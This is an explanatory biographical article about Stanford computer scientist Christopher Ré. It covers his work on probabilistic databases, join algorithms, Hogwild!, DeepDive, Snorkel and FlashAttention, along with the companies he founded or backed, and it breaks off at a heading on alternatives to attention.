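# Christopher Ré: career, research and companies

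## Education, university posts and honours

Christopher Ré is a computer scientist and professor at Stanford University. He began in database theory, moved into machine learning, and won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2015. His Stanford profile lists best-paper awards from leading conferences in database theory, database systems and machine learning. His research group, Hazy Research, produced DeepDive and Snorkel, which help turn documents and rules of thumb into usable data, and FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in modern language models. He has also co-founded several companies, including Together AI.

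A database holds facts in tables, with one record per row, and a query is a request, usually written in the language SQL, for the facts that meet some condition. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training data are the examples from which a computer fits those numbers, and a label is the correct answer attached to an example. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, and fully open source only if the developer also releases the code and data.

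### Cornell, Washington and uncertain data

Ré earned a bachelor's degree from Cornell University in 2001. In The Stanford Daily's *Q&A with Christopher Ré, MacArthur ‘Genius’* (2015), he recalled being "kind of a math student" when Jim Gray, a database researcher and Turing Award winner, spoke to his database class. Gray, who was working with astronomers, told the students that all the world's telescopes eventually write their data to hard disks, so anyone who joined the disks together would have a much bigger telescope. Ré says the talk made him think seriously about a career in data management. He later gave a similar idea as his reason for building DeepDive, saying that scientific knowledge all ends up in publications, where it is in plain view but very hard to use.

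He then completed a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2009 under Dan Suciu. His thesis, *Managing Large-scale Probabilistic Databases*, won the 2010 Jim Gray Doctoral Dissertation Award from SIGMOD, the data management group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Another of Suciu's students had won the first SIGMOD dissertation award in 2006, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Chris Re wins 2010 ACM SIGMOD Jim Gray Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2010).

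Ré's thesis, *Managing Large-scale Probabilistic Databases* (2009), concerns data that may be wrong. An ordinary database treats every record as true, which suits bank transactions, but much other data is less reliable. Sensors make errors, and so do programs that extract information from text. One source may list "J. Smith" where another lists "John Smith", and there can be millions of such pairs, too many to reconcile by hand. Ré gives the example of a search for papers from the last VLDB, a database conference. A standard system will miss papers whose records spell out the conference's full name. A probabilistic database keeps the doubtful matches, assigns a probability to each, and calculates how likely each answer is to be correct.

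Suppose two independent records each support an answer, and their probabilities of being true are 0.8 and 0.5. The answer fails only if both records are false, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the answer holds with probability 0.9.

Calculating an answer's probability is harder when pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose an answer follows from records A and B together, or from A and C together, where A has probability 0.8 and B and C have 0.5 each. Each pair holds with probability 0.4, so treating the pairs as independent gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The correct figure is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, because both pairs fail whenever A is false. Large databases contain many such overlaps. For some queries the exact calculation is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which no one knows how to do efficiently.

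Ré avoided as much of the calculation as possible. Most people want only the ten or so most likely answers, so one of his algorithms, multisimulation, focuses on the candidates that could still make the top ten and ranks them without calculating each probability precisely. He proved that it does at most twice the work of the best possible method. Another technique computes and stores intermediate results ahead of time, which cut some queries from hours to seconds. According to his thesis, these methods together ran complex SQL queries over tens of gigabytes of uncertain data at speeds comparable to those of an ordinary database.

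That speed depended on a deliberately simple model of uncertainty. Rival systems of the time accepted any probability distribution a user could sample from, which made them slower. Ré argued that a simple model let him use techniques from decades of database engineering, and that many of his results would also apply to the richer systems.

### Wisconsin and the join problem

Ré was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 2009 to 2013. Two of his papers from those years later won test-of-time awards, which conferences give to papers that are still influential about a decade after publication.

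The 2012 paper is about joins, which combine database tables that share a column. For example, a database might have three tables of 10,000 rows each, listing which customers bought which products, which shops stock which products, and which customers visit which shops. A triangle query finds every combination of customer, product and shop in which all three pairings hold.

Conventional databases join two tables first and then check the result against the third. If every row of the first two tables lists the same product, the first step pairs each of 10,000 customers with each of 10,000 shops. This creates 100 million rows, almost all of which are discarded after the check against the third table. With N rows in each table, the intermediate result can grow on the order of N². Starting with a different pair helps in this case, but Ngo, Porat and colleagues (2012), in *Worst-case Optimal Join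 Algorithms*, constructed tables for which every choice of first pair produces a large intermediate result.

The final answer can never be nearly that large. Albert Atserias, Martin Grohe and Dániel Marx had already proved a limit on its size. Their method gives each table a weight, so that for every column, the weights of the tables containing it add up to at least 1. The limit is the product of the table sizes, each raised to the power of its weight. In the triangle query each column appears in two tables, so a weight of one half for each table is enough, and the limit is √N × √N × √N, or N^1.5. For tables of 10,000 rows, that is one million trios. Nobody had an algorithm guaranteed to find them in about that many steps.

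Ngo, Ely Porat, Ré and Atri Rudra found one. Their trick was to change strategy from value to value within a single query, according to how common each value is. A simple version for the triangle query goes like this:

1. Call a product "heavy" if more than 100 customers bought it. The purchase table has only 10,000 rows, so there are fewer than 100 heavy products.
2. For each heavy product, go through the 10,000 customer–shop pairs and check whether the customer bought the product and the shop stocks it. That takes at most a million checks.
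3. For the remaining, "light" products, go through the 10,000 product–shop pairs. Each leads to at most 100 customers, and for each customer the algorithm checks whether they visit the shop. That is another million at most.

The total is about two million checks, against 100 million rows for the conventional plan. The full algorithm extends the idea to joins of any number of tables, and the paper proves that, as the data grow, no algorithm can have a better worst case. (The proof also yields a new, step-by-step derivation of the Loomis–Whitney inequality, a classical result in geometry that bounds the size of a solid by the sizes of its shadows.)

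The four left implementation to future work, and a worst-case guarantee is little guide to performance on a typical workload, where a conventional plan may do well. By 2015 Ré was trying to build a system around the theory, and he said in Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientist Christopher Ré named MacArthur fellow* (2015) that first results suggested it could be "orders of magnitude faster than classical approaches". Ngo (2018) reported in *Worst-Case Optimal Join Algorithms* that two variations on this class of algorithm had become the main join methods of commercial database and analytics engines. Commercial use is a harder test than a proof, though Ngo had an interest in the claim because he was by then at RelationalAI, a database company.

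The paper won the best-paper award at PODS, the main conference on database theory, in 2012, and the conference's test-of-time award in 2022.

### Hogwild!

Ré moved into machine learning with the other Wisconsin paper, which he wrote in 2011 with doctoral student Feng Niu and two colleagues, Benjamin Recht and Stephen Wright. All four belonged to an optimization group at the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, which was then only months old, according to UW-Madison's *Professor Stephen Wright Announced Winner of the Test of Time Award* (2020).

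The paper is about stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of training models. The computer picks a training example at random, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on it, makes that change and repeats the process. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the work is hard to divide among processors. The standard solution was locking, in which a processor reserves the parameters it is about to change and any other processor that needs them waits. On a machine with many processors, the waiting can take longer than the arithmetic.

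Hogwild! lets all the processors read and write one shared set of parameters without locks, so they sometimes interfere with each other. Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011) showed in *HOGWILD!* why this does little harm when updates are sparse, meaning that each example affects only a few parameters. In a model that predicts film ratings, for instance, one rating changes only the parameters for that film and that viewer. In the 100 million ratings that Netflix released for a competition, no rating shares a film or viewer with more than 0.25 percent of the others. Two processors working on randomly chosen ratings will therefore rarely use the same parameters. When they do, one of them works from a slightly outdated value, and later steps correct the error.

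The paper puts a bound on the damage. Compared with a single processor, the number of steps needed grows by a factor of at most

1 + 6ρτ + 6τ²Ω√Δ

Here τ is the longest delay, in updates, between reading the parameters and writing the change. Ω is the largest number of parameters that any example touches, Δ is the largest share of examples that touch any one parameter, and ρ is the largest share of examples that overlap with any one example. With no delay, the factor is 1. With very sparse, evenly spread data, it stays close to 1, and ten processors finish nearly ten times faster than one.

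The bound is loose for real data, which are less evenly distributed. With the Netflix figures, a delay of ten updates and Ω at 2, the formula allows almost 60 times as many steps, several times more than ten processors could make up for. The experiments showed no such slowdown. The theorem also assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped error function and covers a simplified procedure that changes one parameter per step, which differs slightly from the program the team ran. The case for Hogwild! therefore depends at least as much on the measurements as on the proof.

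On ten cores, Hogwild! ran about three times as fast as a single processor at classifying Reuters news stories, more than four times as fast at picking out organs in an abdominal scan, and nine times as fast at matching names across web pages. The news stories should have been hard to speed up, because some words appear in a large share of the articles, which makes updates collide often. The team also timed Hogwild! against a round-robin scheme, in which processors take turns to write. After 20 passes over the data on ten cores, both had practically the same error.

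| Task | Hogwild! (seconds) | Round-robin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying Reuters news stories | 9.5 | 61.8 |
| Predicting Netflix ratings | 301 | 2,569 |
| Predicting ratings, KDD Cup 2011 data | 877.5 | 7,139 |
| Matching names across web pages | 230 | 413.5 |
| Segmenting an abdominal scan | 1,181 | 7,467 |

In the paper, the team claims an advantage of "an order of magnitude" over schemes that use locks. This makes their method look slightly better than it is, because round-robin, one of the locking schemes, performed poorly on most of these tasks. On the Netflix data, ten processors taking turns were 62 percent slower than one processor alone, so the comparison with a single processor is the better guide. Locks also matter less as each step gets slower. When the team added an artificial delay, round-robin matched their method once a step took longer than about a millisecond.

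"Hogwild!" won the test-of-time award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. The conference called it the first paper to show how to run stochastic gradient descent in parallel without locks while keeping strong performance guarantees. The guarantees were new. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had earlier proved that training with outdated values still reaches the right answer, but they had not shown how fast.

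Ré himself was more offhand about Hogwild!, calling it "more like an art project" in Stanford HAI's *How a “Crazy Idea” Overturned the Conventional Rules of Machine Learning* (2020). He said the exclamation mark mocked his field's love of tortured acronyms. He also said that Google followed it with a system called Downpour SGD, and that most companies at least played with the idea. He thought people would have come to study machine learning and computer systems together without the paper, but it was the turning point for him personally. At the time, someone warned him that entering such a new field was a career mistake because he might not get tenure.

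### Stanford and the MacArthur Fellowship

Ré moved to Stanford as an assistant professor in 2013. In September 2015, when he was 36, the MacArthur Foundation named him one of that year's 24 fellows. The fellowship paid $625,000 over five years, and the foundation's *Computer Scientist Christopher Ré, 2015 MacArthur Fellow* (2015) describes it as a grant with no strings attached.

The MacArthur Foundation said it chose Ré for "democratizing big data analytics" with open-source tools that bring machine learning into ordinary databases. Most of its citation, *Christopher Ré*, covers DeepDive and its uses in drug research and in tracing human trafficking networks. The citation also mentions Hogwild! and Bismarck, a system that runs many kinds of statistical analysis inside a database without separate code for each.

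Ré emphasised the technology's social uses. He told The Stanford Daily that the foundation had told his group it was interested in seeing them take the technology to new places, such as the anti-trafficking work with DARPA, the US defence research agency. He credited colleagues at Stanford and said, "I got picked out of the hat". He planned to spend some of the money on ideas too odd to attract ordinary funding.

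His other honours also shift from databases towards machine learning. He received the National Science Foundation's CAREER award for promising young faculty in 2011 and a Sloan Fellowship in 2013, according to the biography *Prof. Christopher Re, Stanford University* (2014). In 2014 the best-paper award at SIGMOD, a leading database conference, went to his work on a framework for feature engineering, which means choosing which properties of the data a model uses. The VLDB Endowment (2015) gave him its early career award for combining machine learning with database techniques at scale. He received a best-paper award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2016. In 2022 papers with his students won the best-paper prize at MIDL, a medical imaging conference, and were runners-up at three machine learning conferences.

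Ré's Stanford profile does not list his latest award. ACM SIGMOD's *PODS Test of Time Award* (2025) records a second such prize for him, for *Joins via Geometric Resolutions*, a 2015 paper with Mahmoud Abo Khamis, Ngo and Rudra. The 2012 algorithm gives the same guarantee for all tables of a given size. The University at Buffalo's *Rudra and team win third Test of Time Award in five years* explains that the later algorithm exploits structure in the particular tables, so that easy data take less work. The third award in that headline is for a paper that Ré did not co-write.

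### Current roles

Ré is a professor at Stanford, according to his profile for the 2026–27 academic year. Some Stanford pages still list him as an associate professor, the rank he held in 2020. He heads Hazy Research and belongs to the Stanford AI Lab, the university's Machine Learning Group and its Center for Research on Foundation Models. His home page lists eleven doctoral students and describes the lab's real goal as helping students become professors, entrepreneurs and researchers. According to the page, more than a dozen former members are now professors.

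Ré is also an investor. On a disclosure page at Stanford University, he writes that he built and owns an investment firm called Factory "with friends and family", and that he co-founded a venture capital firm, Modern Capital. He also advises GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm. The page lists six current companies that he co-founded, fifteen more whose founders he helped before they had formed a company, and dozens in which he is an adviser or investor. Those fifteen include Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, and Modular, which makes software for running AI models. Ré says he publishes the list to disclose conflicts of interest, not to advertise his record. He has a financial stake in many of the businesses that his research and public comments on AI affect.

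## From documents to training data: DeepDive, Snorkel and the companies they led to

DeepDive, the main subject of Ré's MacArthur citation, reads documents and builds a database from the facts in them. Ré calls such material "dark data", meaning text, tables and images that people can read but can't query. The hardest part turned out to be getting enough labelled examples, so his group built a second system, Snorkel, to produce them.

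### How DeepDive works

Shin, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Incremental Knowledge Base Construction Using DeepDive*, explain the system with a database of married couples, which DeepDive compiles from news articles:

1. DeepDive stores the articles one sentence per row, and standard language tools mark the parts of speech and the names.
2. It lists every pair of people who appear in the same sentence as a candidate couple. Most candidates are wrong, but the net has to be wide, because a couple missed here can never reach the database.
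3. The user writes rules that pick out evidence. One rule records the phrase between the two names, such as "and his wife".
4. The user supplies an incomplete list of real married couples. DeepDive labels every sentence that mentions one of these couples as a true example. Pairs in some other relationship, such as siblings, provide false examples.
5. From the examples, DeepDive learns how much weight each phrase deserves. It then uses statistical inference to give every candidate a probability.
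6. The user keeps the candidates above some threshold, often 0.95, as the finished database. After looking through the mistakes, the user changes the rules and runs the system again.

The fourth step, distant supervision, produces some bad labels, since a newspaper can mention a husband and wife in a sentence that has nothing to do with their marriage. With enough sentences these errors matter less, because "and his wife" still appears far more often between the names of spouses than between those of siblings.

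Earlier systems usually worked as a pipeline, in which each stage made a final decision and passed it, with any mistakes, to the next. DeepDive leaves uncertain facts undecided and resolves them together. A version for fossil research, for example, had to determine the ages of rock formations. The Namurian age is part of the Carboniferous period, so evidence that a formation is Carboniferous makes a Namurian date more likely. The user can link the two candidate facts, and DeepDive estimates from the data how strong the link is.

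The drawback is the amount of calculation. The fossil version had more than 200 million uncertain facts and 300 million links, far too many to calculate exact probabilities. DeepDive estimates them by Gibbs sampling. It repeatedly redraws each fact as true or false, based on the current values of the facts linked to it, and counts how often each comes out true. This could take hours on a 48-core machine, and users had to repeat it whenever they changed a rule. Shin and colleagues found ways to reuse earlier results, which made a series of six versions of one system run 22 times faster with almost the same output.

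The output is a probabilistic database, the kind of database Ré studied in his doctoral thesis. Each fact in it has a probability, and about 90 percent of the facts with a probability of 0.9 should be true.

### Fossils, genes and human trafficking

The most careful comparison with human readers comes from palaeontology. More than 380 scientists had spent about nine person-years entering facts from some 40,000 publications into the Paleobiology Database. In *A Machine Reading System for Assembling Synthetic Paleontological Databases*, Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2014) ran PaleoDeepDive, a version of DeepDive for fossil research, on 11,782 of the same documents. Eight scientists then checked 481 facts about the classification of species against the original papers, without knowing whether a person or the machine had extracted them. On average, they found errors in 10 percent of the facts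 extracted by the machine and 14 percent of those extracted by people. The scientists' estimates varied by five or six percentage points, so the machine's accuracy was similar to that of people rather than clearly better.

Peters and colleagues also caution that the two databases are not strictly comparable. PaleoDeepDive extracted 192,365 classifications from these documents, while people extracted 79,913, but many of the extra ones only stated that a species belongs to a genus, which people often skip. People also added their own knowledge. An earlier version of the study, *A machine-compiled macroevolutionary history of Phanerozoic life* (2014), reports that about half of the fossil ages in the human database do not appear in the cited paper, because scientists had filled in better dates from elsewhere.

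Other accounts were more favorable to DeepDive. In his slides *Using Scalable Inference to Build DeepDive*, Ré gave preliminary figures for precision (the share of extracted facts that are correct) of 94 percent for DeepDive and 84 percent for the volunteers. The MacArthur Foundation wrote that DeepDive had "proved to be more accurate than human annotation", which is a stronger claim than the blind test can support.

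The foundation also cited DeepDive's use in pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect people's response to drugs, to extract links between genes, diseases and drugs. *Large-scale extraction of gene interactions from full-text literature using DeepDive* (Mallory, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a related project that ran DeepDive on more than 100,000 articles to find genes that interact. On 71 articles from which curators had already recorded the interactions, DeepDive's precision was 76 percent and its recall, the share of the recorded interactions that it found, was 49 percent. About two thirds of the 3,356 gene pairs it extracted from the whole collection were missing from BioGRID, a leading database of such interactions.

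Ré's group used DeepDive in MEMEX, a DARPA programme, to extract details such as phone numbers, prices and locations from online sex advertisements. These details could help investigators find trafficking victims. Ré reported in his slides that the system was running within six months, had processed more than 35 million documents, and had a precision above 90 percent for most kinds of fact. He also wrote that the New York district attorney was using MEMEX data in all of that year's trafficking investigations, and that arrests had followed. The slides are Ré's own account and do not separate DeepDive's contribution from the rest of MEMEX.

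### The shortage of labels

Distant supervision works only where someone has already compiled a list of facts, and many fields have no such list. Palaeontologists had such a list, and the fossil team found that 2 percent of its references would have given PaleoDeepDive enough training data for a comparable result. Mallory and colleagues used BioGRID and similar databases to label more than 100,000 candidates.

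Deep learning made the shortage worse. Neural networks could find useful patterns in text and images by themselves, so users no longer had to write rules describing the evidence. But the networks often needed tens of thousands of labelled examples, or even millions. In medicine or intelligence work, only an expert can supply the labels, and the expert has to start again if the project's definitions change halfway through.

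Ré's group proposed having experts write short programs that label the data. *Data Programming* (2016) introduced this method, called data programming, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described the complete system the group built around it. Data programming is a form of weak supervision, which means training a model on labels from cheap, noisy sources instead of labels made by hand.

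Each program, called a labelling function, votes on the label of an example or abstains. Suppose the task is to find sentences that say a chemical causes a disease. One function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes yes if the chemical comes first, votes no if the disease does, and abstains if the word is absent. Another function might look up the pair in a medical database. The functions will often disagree, and some are much more accurate than others, but it is not obvious which, because there are no correct labels to check them against.

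Snorkel estimates their accuracies from how often they agree. Suppose that three functions vote on every example, that half the examples are truly yes, and that the functions make their errors independently. Count a yes as +1 and a no as −1. The product of two votes is then +1 when the functions agree and −1 when they disagree. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the average product is

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

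Say the first and second functions agree on 66 percent of examples. Their average product is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. The first and third agree on 58 percent, which gives 0.16, and the second and third on 54 percent, which gives 0.08. That makes three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the first function's accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

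So 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first function is right 90 percent of the time. The other two are right 70 and 60 percent of the time. The method has to assume that each function is right more than half the time, because the other square root, −0.8, would make the first function right only 10 percent of the time.

Now suppose the first function votes yes on an example and the other two vote no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108, and if it is no, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability of yes is therefore 0.108 / 0.150 = 0.72, even though a simple majority vote would give no. Snorkel uses this probability as the training label, so the final model learns less from a doubtful example than from a clear one.

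The 2017 system also handled abstentions, and it estimated accuracies by searching for the values that made the observed votes most probable. It used the same information.

These estimates can be badly wrong when functions share their errors. Suppose the third function is a copy of the second. The two always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.32 with the first. The same equations then give both copies an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and lower the first function's estimate from 90 percent to 66. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example, with five independent functions that are 99 percent accurate and five identical ones that guess at random. A model that assumes independence rates the random functions as perfect and the accurate ones as no better than chance.

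Such overlaps are common, because people write several versions of the same rule or draw on databases that copy from each other. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of functions that agree unusually often and accounts for the connection. Including every possible pair would take about 45 minutes for 100 functions and 10,000 examples. A faster method picks out the important pairs in 15 seconds, but the user or the software must decide how strong a connection has to be to count.

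The last step is to train an ordinary model on the weighted labels. This model can learn patterns that none of the functions contain. One test sentence described myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 labelling functions abstained, but the final model correctly identified magnesium as the cause. The functions and the model can use different kinds of data. In one project the functions were applied to radiologists' written reports, and the resulting labels were used to train a model whose only input was the X-rays.

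### The 2017 results

The 2016 paper had only anecdotal evidence that experts would find writing labelling functions easier than labelling by hand. To test this, Ratner and colleagues invited 15 researchers, most with little experience of text mining, to a two-day workshop. The participants spent 2.5 hours writing functions to identify married couples in news articles, and the team compared the resulting models with models trained on seven hours of hand labels.

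The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. The participants' models averaged 30.4, which was 45.5 percent higher than the hand-labelled models' average of 20.9. Of the 14 people who completed the task, eight built models that matched or beat the hand-labelled ones. The participants needed to write little code, with a median of ten functions, each typically two lines long.

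The claim that Snorkel users "build models 2.8× faster" comes from dividing seven hours by 2.5. The 2.5 hours exclude the teaching, which filled the rest of a seven-hour day. The participants did no hand labelling for comparison, so the team simulated it with batches of 2,500 labels from online workers, at ten seconds per label. The longer journal version of *Snorkel* adds that with 55 random batches instead of 15, the hand-labelled average rises to 22.5, which would reduce the gain to about 35 percent.

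The team also wrote functions of its own and compared the results with much larger hand-labelled training sets. Snorkel came within an average of 3.60 percent, a figure that rests on four tasks:

| Task | Measure | Snorkel | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases | F1 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | F1 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal lung X-rays | AUC | 72.0 | 76.2 |
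| Opinions in tweets about the weather | Accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 68.8 |

(AUC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random abnormal X-ray above a random normal one.)

On the news articles, the model trained with Snorkel did as well as one trained on the large hand-labelled set, but more than half of the couples it extracted were still wrong. Weighting the votes mattered less than the theory might suggest. Compared with a plain average of the votes, it improved the final models by 5.81 percent on average, but by only half a point on health records. Weighting helps most when each example gets a few conflicting votes. With fewer votes, there is little to resolve, and with many, the majority is usually right.

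Snorkel nonetheless spread quickly. The journal version lists Google, Intel, Microsoft, Facebook and Stanford Hospital among its users, and Google worked with the group on a version of Snorkel for its own data. The paper also notes that the method does not fit tasks that are hard to capture in short rules, or fields with little unlabelled data to run the rules on.

### What large language models changed

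The 2017 experiments used small models built for a single task. Today anyone can ask a large language model to find the married couples in an article without writing rules or building a training set.

Ré's research moved the same way. The Hazy Research blog has four posts on weak supervision from 2019 and early 2020, and by November 2022 he was writing about "How Foundation Models Changed our Work". One of the group's 2023 projects, Evaporate, returned to DeepDive's task of turning documents into tables, according to the abstracts on Snorkel AI's *Chris Ré* page. A language model either extracted the values from each document directly or wrote a program to extract them. DeepDive's users had to write this kind of code themselves.

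Language models can also do the labelling, but someone still has to check whether the labels are right. According to the abstract of Embroid, another 2023 project, a first prompt takes little effort to write, but improving it often requires a lot of labelled data because the user needs to measure whether each change helped. Embroid instead tries to correct the model's predictions without any new labels.

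Language models have largely replaced labelling functions, but Snorkel's central problem of how far to trust each noisy source remains. Developers often have a language model produce many answers to a question and use other models to judge which is best. Those judges are also unreliable. Weaver, a 2025 project from Ré's group, combines several weak judges, and the researchers found that giving the judges different weights worked significantly better than counting them equally.

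### Lattice and Inductiv

Ré founded Lattice in 2015 with Michael Cafarella, Raphael Hoffmann and Feng Niu, according to CIOL, a technology news site. Niu had worked with Ré on Hogwild! as a doctoral student. Cafarella was a professor at the University of Michigan and a co-creator of Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large datasets. The University of Michigan's *Apple acquires “dark data” startup Lattice* (2017) confirms that the company's technology came from DeepDive.

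Apple bought Lattice in 2017. It confirmed the purchase to Fortune but not the price, which one source put at between $175 million and $200 million (Rao, 2017, *Apple Just Acquired This Little-Known Artificial Intelligence Startup*). Nearly 20 engineers moved to Apple, which makes the reported price roughly $9 million to $10 million per engineer. Apple did not say why it bought the company.

Inductiv applied similar ideas to finding and correcting errors in existing databases. According to the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo-based AI start-up Inductiv acquired by Apple* (2020), it grew out of HoloClean, an open-source project that Waterloo's Ihab Ilyas led from 2017, with Theodoros Rekatsinas of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ré. HoloClean uses statistical inference to spot values that are probably wrong or missing and suggest replacements.

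Accounts of who founded Inductiv differ slightly. SlashGear's *Apple Acquires Inductiv* names only Ilyas and Rekatsinas as founders and says the company was founded in 2019. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Machine-Learning Startup to Improve Data Used in Siri* (2020) and Ré's page at Snorkel AI list all three professors as co-founders. Apple bought the company in 2020, when it had at most ten employees. Bloomberg could not determine whether any of the founders had joined Apple, and Ré kept his post at Stanford.

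### Snorkel AI

Snorkel AI, which launched in 2019, is still independent. Ré is a co-founder, and Alexander Ratner, the first author of the 2017 paper, became chief executive. In 2021 the company raised $85 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its business was then close to the research. Fortune (2021) described it as a data-labelling specialist, and Ratner gave the example of financial firms that need to tag documents with keywords.

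Snorkel AI has since moved towards data from human experts and the evaluation of AI systems. In 2025 it raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion. The same year it launched Snorkel Evaluate, which helps businesses test specialised AI systems, and Expert Data-as-a-Service, which supplies them with expert data.

In September 2026 Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and described itself as a "frontier AI data lab". Its customers now include leading AI developers, according to Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026). It sells them datasets and simulated environments where AI agents practise tasks or take tests.

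Insight Partners and S32 led the round. The other investors included GV, which Ré advises, and Factory, apparently the investment firm he owns. HedgeCo.Net's *Snorkel AI Raised $350 Million at a $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no revenue figures. The valuation is a sign of investors' appetite for AI training data. It is weak evidence of what labelling functions are worth, because the company, which grew out of a method for avoiding hand labelling, now sells much else and depends partly on human experts.

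Some sources also name Ré as a co-founder of Numbers Station, a data analysis start-up. His page at Snorkel AI lists only Lattice, Inductiv, Snorkel AI and the chip maker SambaNova as his companies. But it also omits Together AI, which he did co-found, so the omission of Numbers Station doesn't rule out that he co-founded it.

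## Making models run faster: FlashAttention, SambaNova and Together AI

Much of Ré's later research is about speed. Hogwild! had cut the time processors spend waiting for each other, but processors running today's models more often wait for data. Most AI runs on GPUs, chips that began as graphics processors, and their arithmetic has sped up much more than their memory. A program can therefore finish sooner by moving less data, even if it does more arithmetic.

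### FlashAttention

Attention is the step in which a transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others. The model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by how well the query of one matches the key of the other. A formula called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

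For n tokens, the scores fill an n × n table. At n = 8,192, the table has 67 million entries and takes up about 134 MB at two bytes each. Each of a model's many attention heads makes separate comparisons and needs its own table.

The table of attention scores is too big for a GPU's fastest memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports its main measurements on the A100, a GPU with at least 40 GB of main memory but only about 20 MB of fast on-chip memory, split among 108 processors. The on-chip memory moves data roughly ten times as fast as main memory. Standard attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting weights and reads those back too. With 8,192 tokens, that moves more than 500 MB per head to produce an output of about 1 MB.

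FlashAttention never stores the whole table. Tri Dao led the work as a student in Ré's group, and the method goes like this:

1. Load a block of keys and values into fast memory.
2. Load a block of queries, along with the results so far for those tokens.
3. Compute that small piece of the table, use it to update the results, and throw it away.
4. Write the updated results to main memory and continue until every query has met every key.

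The difficulty is softmax, because each weight depends on the total for its whole row. FlashAttention handles this by keeping running totals. Suppose a row has four tokens with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and weights of 1, 3, 4 and 2 before they are scaled to add up to 1. The first block holds the first two tokens. Their total weight is 4, and their average value is (1 × 10 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 17.5. The second block adds a weight of 6 and a weighted sum of 4 × 30 + 2 × 40 = 200. The new average is (4 × 17.5 + 200) / 10 = 27, the same result as processing the full row at once.

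The weights are exponentials of the scores and can become too large for the computer to store, so the program first subtracts the row's largest score so far from each score. If a later block contains a larger score, the program scales down the old total to match. When the largest score rises from 3 to 5, for example, it multiplies the old total by e⁻², or about 0.14.

Training needs the table a second time, to work out how to change the parameters. FlashAttention recomputes it block by block from the saved totals, which takes more arithmetic but much less data movement. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on GPT-2 medium, an early language model, with 1,024 tokens:

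| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention but was still almost six times as fast. Many earlier methods reduced the arithmetic by approximating attention, but they often saved no time because their designs didn't account for how long it takes to move data.

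The paper also proves that the amount of data standard attention moves grows with n², while the amount FlashAttention moves grows with n²d²/M, where d is the length of each query and M is the size of the fast memory. With d at 64 and M at 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about one twelfth. This ignores constant factors, but it is close to the ninefold reduction in the table. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory. The proof is similar in kind to the 2012 result on database joins, and Atri Rudra co-authored both papers. The FlashAttention paper cites joins as an earlier case where designing around data movement helped.

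In 2022 FlashAttention trained BERT-large, another early language model, 15 percent faster than the record on a standard industry benchmark. It trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as widely used software. Those baselines are now obsolete. The more lasting effect was that models could handle longer text, because the memory needed for attention now grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that the arithmetic still grows with the square, so doubling the text quadruples the work. In the 2022 tests, some approximate methods began to run faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 tokens.

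Software this closely fitted to a chip needs rewriting when the chip changes. PyTorch, the developer of a popular machine learning framework, explains that FlashAttention-3 did not work on Nvidia's Blackwell chips because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it relied on. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues introduced the current version in *FlashAttention-4* (March 2026). Dao is a co-author, but Ré is not. On Blackwell, matrix multiplication has become so fast that calculating the exponentials and moving data within the chip now cause the delays. The new version overlaps these steps with the multiplication. In a blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, the team reports that it reaches 71 percent of a B200 chip's maximum speed and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library.

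PyTorch has since built FlashAttention-4 into FlexAttention, its tool for writing custom forms of attention. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), a draft from September 2026, reports an average speed gain of 7.3 percent over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases, although the new version was slightly slower in one of the four kinds of calculation timed. Jay Shah worked on both programs, so the new version is more a refinement from the same circle of researchers than a rival approach.

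### Alternatives to attention

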